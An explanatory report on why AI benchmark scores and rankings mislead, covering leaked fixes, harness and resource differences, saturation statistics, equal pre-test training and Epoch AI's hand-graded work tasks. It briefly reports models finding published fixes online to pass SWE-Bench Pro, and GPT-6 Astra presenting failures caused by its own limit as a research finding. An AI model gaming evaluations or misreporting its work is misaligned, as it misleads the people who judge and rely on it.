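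The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that doesn't sell models, saw the same behaviour. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes models finding fixes online and in the project's history until CAIS blocked both. With both blocked, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. This fits Cursor's finding that Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from looking up fixes, although the two harnesses differed in other ways.

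Differences between harnesses can affect scores as much as looking up answers does. CAIS found that, with the same sources blocked, GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% in a plain command-line harness and 50.7% in OpenAI's Codex tool. A closed harness might also lower a score by removing something useful, such as online documentation. Cursor still let models download software packages, and Opus 4.6's score barely fell, so the restrictions themselves don't seem to make the tasks much harder. But newer models may use the web more for legitimate purposes, and Cursor's comparison can't separate the effect of losing that help from the effect of losing access to the fixes.

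Engineers look things up too, and if someone has already fixed a bug, applying that fix is usually sensible. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow this. With open access, a score can fairly measure how well a model gets a job done using whatever is available. It is a weaker measure of reasoning, or of how the model would handle a new bug, which may have relevant documentation and old discussions but no existing fix.

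## Whether the faults change which model comes first

Someone who accepts all these faults can still defend a benchmark as a way to rank models, and many readers only want to know which model is better. If leaked answers and bad tests shift every model's score by a similar amount, the benchmark still ranks the models correctly even though the scores are wrong.

The defence works when models' scores are far apart, but it is much weaker for the leading models, which often differ by fewer points than the faults can add or remove. In Cursor's study, for example, blocking access to published fixes moved one model from ninth place to last.

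### How close the leaders are

Akhtar and colleagues measured how close the top models' scores are on 60 text benchmarks, including coding ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that score, they call the benchmark stagnant, and scores may spread out again as models improve.

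Their saturation index compares the first model's score, s₁, with the fifth's, s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly how much the gap would vary if the evaluator drew different sets of tasks of the same size. The index is 1 if the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

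The standard error depends on the number of tasks, *m*:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Akhtar and colleagues set *m* to the square root of the number of tasks. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and using the actual number would leave the largest ones with almost no measured uncertainty.

This choice makes a large difference. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the first model scores 81% and the fifth scores 78%. Using the square root of the number of tasks, about 22, gives a standard error of 12.1 points, an R of 0.25 and an index of 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. Using all 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.6 points, an R of 1.18 and an index of 0.25, which counts as low.

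Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. When they used the full number of tasks instead of its square root, only 11 benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The order from least to most saturated changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare benchmarks with each other, but the claim that nearly half are saturated depends on using the square root.

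Using the full number also has a drawback. If five equally good models have scores that differ only by luck, and their errors are independent, the best will typically lead the worst by about 1.6 standard errors. That gives an index of about 0.07, or low saturation, even though the models do not really differ. For a gap to count as real by the usual 95% standard, R must exceed 1.96, where the index is only 0.02. A benchmark with a low index may therefore be unable to separate its first model from its fifth, let alone from its second.

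The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all scored 20% would get an index of 1.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend more test items partly for this reason. The advice is sound, but the formula for the saturation index guarantees part of this result. With scores of 81% and 78%, raising the number of tasks from 100 to 10,000 lowers the index from 0.97 to 0.76 without any change in the models. The effect of age is small and doesn't come from the formula. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

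### Whether private tests stay useful for longer

Akhtar and colleagues expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones, but found no detectable difference. They advised benchmark builders not to rely on secrecy alone.

But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reliably reveal even a large benefit from privacy. If half of public benchmarks were highly saturated and privacy cut that share to a quarter, a sample of four private benchmarks would still contain two or more saturated ones about 26% of the time. In those cases, the private group would look no better than the public one.

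Saturation is also a different problem from leakage. The leading models on a private benchmark can reach similar scores because they have learned to do the task, or because their developers have trained them for its format. The main reason to keep tasks secret is to stop models from scoring well by memory, and a count of saturated benchmarks doesn't measure memorization. A leak that reached only one of the leading models could lower the index by inflating that model's score and putting it ahead of the others.

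Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of comparable age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older on average, so Akhtar and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of crowdsourcing from that of age.

### Comparing two models task by task

Both models attempt the same tasks, but the index treats their scores as if each came from a separate set. An evaluator can use the shared tasks to distinguish the models better.

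Return to the 500 tasks, where one model solves 405 and the other 390. Tasks that both solve or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If the first model alone solves *b* tasks and the second alone solves *c*, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

where *n* is the total number of tasks. If the models' failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 163 tasks, and this formula would give the same 2.6 points as before.

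Models usually fail many of the same tasks, because most of them can't solve the hard or broken ones. The five leading systems that Brand and Denain examined all failed the same 85 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If failures were independent, five systems that each solved 70% of the benchmark would all fail only about one task.

If the two models disagree on only 45 tasks, and the first solves 30 of those and the second 15, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the 3-point lead is more than two standard errors. Tossing a coin 45 times would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. An evaluator who compared only the models' total scores would need about 1,800 tasks to get the same precision.

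Many leaderboards show only totals, so a reader can't make this comparison unless the evaluator publishes the result for each task. Luck also affects the scores, since a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, but running each model several times reduces this effect.

But a more precise comparison doesn't make the result fair. If the first model solved ten of its 30 tasks only because it had seen the fixes, the split without them would be 20 to 15, and 35 coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. So ten leaked fixes in 500 tasks would be enough to make a doubtful lead look convincing.

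Cost and speed may still separate the leading models if accuracy no longer does. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 runs, and Claude Fable 5 in 57. Fable 5.1's runs cost $75 in total, compared with $120 for Opus 5 and $146 for Fable 5, and its median run was the shortest of the three. The accuracy figures can't establish an order among these models, but a customer would still have a reason to prefer Fable 5.1 for its lower cost and shorter runs.

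### Unequal machines, tools and attempts

Two models can be run on the same test under different conditions, and those conditions often change the scores by more than the gap between the models. This matters most when a model works as an agent, running commands and installing software.

The Terminal-Bench benchmark gives the model an instruction and a computer that it controls by typing commands, then runs a test script on the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the least and the most computing resources. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time.

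According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic compared six setups. Giving a task up to three times its specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, such as crashes unrelated to the model's work. Beyond that, extra resources helped models solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

If crashes ruin 5% of the runs in which each model would have succeeded, all scores shrink in proportion and the order stays the same. If the crashes affect only one laboratory's machines, its model might fall from 60% to 57% and drop behind a rival at 58%. Extra resources can change the order even when every model gets them, because a model that tends to install large packages will gain more than one that writes everything itself. There may be no neutral amount of memory, so the evaluator has to choose an amount and publish it.

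Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, its maintainers first ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits on time, processing power and memory that did not affect the scores. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. They also repaired faulty tasks and removed saturated ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

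Resources are only part of the harness. CAIS found a 12-point difference between two harnesses with the same model and the same sources blocked, twice the effect that Anthropic found from resources. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, notes that Terminal-Bench scores measure a model and an agent tool together. Some of these tools also set or adjust the model's reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before acting) in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct.

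Epoch AI's charts show every such pairing, but its leaderboard lists only the best one for each model. This favours models that more people have tried. Suppose five submissions for a model are equally good and luck moves each score by about 2 points. The highest score will average about 2.3 points above the true level, while a rival's single submission will on average score at its true level.

No study has cleanly separated the effect of effort settings from that of the rest of the harness. GPT-5's higher score on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, followed several changes made at once, so the effort setting's contribution is unknown. This problem especially affects comparisons across model generations. OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra compares its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles, with the scores of older models. MindStudio, a software company, objects that the older models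 were tested under less favourable conditions. Astra had an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. MindStudio accepts that this may be a fair way to test a product that normally works like that, but the older models then need to be tested the same way.

Changing the number of attempts per task can reverse the ranking of two models even when the tests have no faults. If one model always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never the other 40, and a second has an even chance on every task, the first leads by 60% to 50% on average with one attempt per task. With two attempts, the second leads by 75% to 60%. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check an answer and ask again.

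### Adding up many benchmarks

If each benchmark has different faults, combining many benchmarks might cancel the faults out. This is the best argument for trusting an overall ranking, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is a prominent attempt to build one this way.

Epoch AI can't simply average the scores, because models have taken different tests and 80% on an easy one means less than 40% on a hard one. It instead fits a statistical model like those used for school examinations. Each language model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

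expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The curve also limits the influence of saturated benchmarks. With an invented slope of 0.1, two models with capabilities of 169 and 166 should score 71% and 65% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 120, both should score about 99%, so it provides almost no evidence of which model is ahead.

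Combining benchmarks reduces only the errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. Suppose faults move a model's score by about 5 points on each of 25 equally weighted benchmarks. If the faults are unrelated, the error in the average is about 1 point. If they have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because the model has read the solutions to many public benchmarks, the error is 2.9 points, and adding more benchmarks with the same correlation would not bring it below 2.7.

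A single number also doesn't show how results differ between subjects. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. It uses index scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and figures that two software companies, Improvado and MindStudio, collected for their own comparisons.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
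| Epoch index, all subjects | 166 | 164 | Lee |
| Epoch index, software engineering | 164 | 167 | Lee |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 | Improvado |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | MindStudio |

Astra leads overall and Fable leads in software engineering, but Astra is also ahead on Terminal-Bench, which includes a lot of programming. Improvado reports that Fable is first on LMArena's agent leaderboard, though the error margins overlap. These results could all be correct, because the two models are close enough for the choice of tasks to decide the order.

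Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give slightly different overall scores for October, 169 for Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1, but the order is the same. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol was one point behind. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some models' scores in the index's cybersecurity version come from only a few tests.

A benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis shows a similar split for a newer model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they describe it as bad at software engineering, so the overall ranking could mislead someone choosing a model to write code.

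### Giving every model the same preparation

The disagreement extends beyond two close rivals. Zhang (2026) reports how well 24 benchmarks agreed on the order of 61 language models, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about 24% of the pairs. They probably disagree more about the leading models, because models that are far apart in ability are easy to order.

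One possible cause is that some models have been trained for a particular kind of test, even if they have seen none of its questions. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions may do better on a multiple-choice test than an equally able model that wasn't, just as a student does better after working through past papers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and argue that it can explain why one family of models seems superior to another. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same relevant data before testing it.

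Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this remedy across the 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the average agreement afterwards was 0.76. At that level, two benchmarks disagree on the order of roughly 12% of model pairs on average, half as many as before. This is good evidence that unequal practice causes much of the disagreement, though agreement alone doesn't prove that the new order is right.

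The result depends on finding suitable practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection. An evaluator who chose different practice material could therefore get a different ranking.

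Wang and Heckel train each model on the benchmark's own questions, mostly without the answers, instead of using separate training data. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers the remaining questions many times, and the training rewards it for matching its most common answer to each. The choice of the first question changed the MATH500 score by less than one point. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of the set and tested them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same on both halves.

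Wang and Heckel then compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published results, those versions led the original by 27 points on average. The lead almost vanished after all the models received equal preparation. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning actually reflect greater familiarity with the task.

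Part of the change may be because the first set of scores came from other researchers' papers and the second from Wang and Heckel's own runs. The preparation also trains reasoning, so it may give the original model some of the training the improved versions had already received. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, still kept their lead.

Equal preparation would be harder for code, because a majority vote works when each question has one short answer, and two correct programs can look completely different. Evaluators could vote on the programs' outputs instead, or fine-tune the models on practice problems such as the training half of APPS. Either way, they would have to train the model, which the developers of most leading models don't fully allow.

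Equal preparation also can't correct for contamination, because training all models on the same practice problems does not give the others the leaked answers that one of them has memorized. Zhang and colleagues recommend equal preparation for judging what a model could achieve after adaptation, and direct testing for judging a model that people will use as it is.

### Two leading models graded by hand

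Epoch AI has tested the leading models against the standards for human work as well as on benchmarks. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. The score was the share of the requirements for an employee's work that the model met, so 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

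GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, although Astra was three points ahead on the index. Hong and colleagues stress that work at this level would still go back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Both the experiment and the chart could have passed a test that checked only whether the code ran.

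A month later, the successors to these models fell short as well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for employees. A top place on the index therefore doesn't mean a model can do this work unaided.

October's tie doesn't prove that Astra and Fable 5.1 are equally good at Epoch's work. With 11 tasks, and differences between the models that varied by about 30 points from task to task, the standard error of the average difference would be 9 points. One model could be 10 points better in the long run and still tie by chance. Attempting each task only once adds to the uncertainty, and hand graders must judge what counts as meeting a requirement.

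The comparison also covers much more than programming. In October, models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to decide what was worth doing. Astra's lead on the index and the tie in Epoch's own work can both be accurate if the lead comes mainly from mathematics, where Lee reports a record score for Astra, and Epoch's tasks needed little mathematics. The hand-graded results are therefore a good reason not to choose a research assistant by its index score alone, but weak evidence that the index ranks the models wrongly as programmers.

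Hand-graded tasks also become too easy. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.
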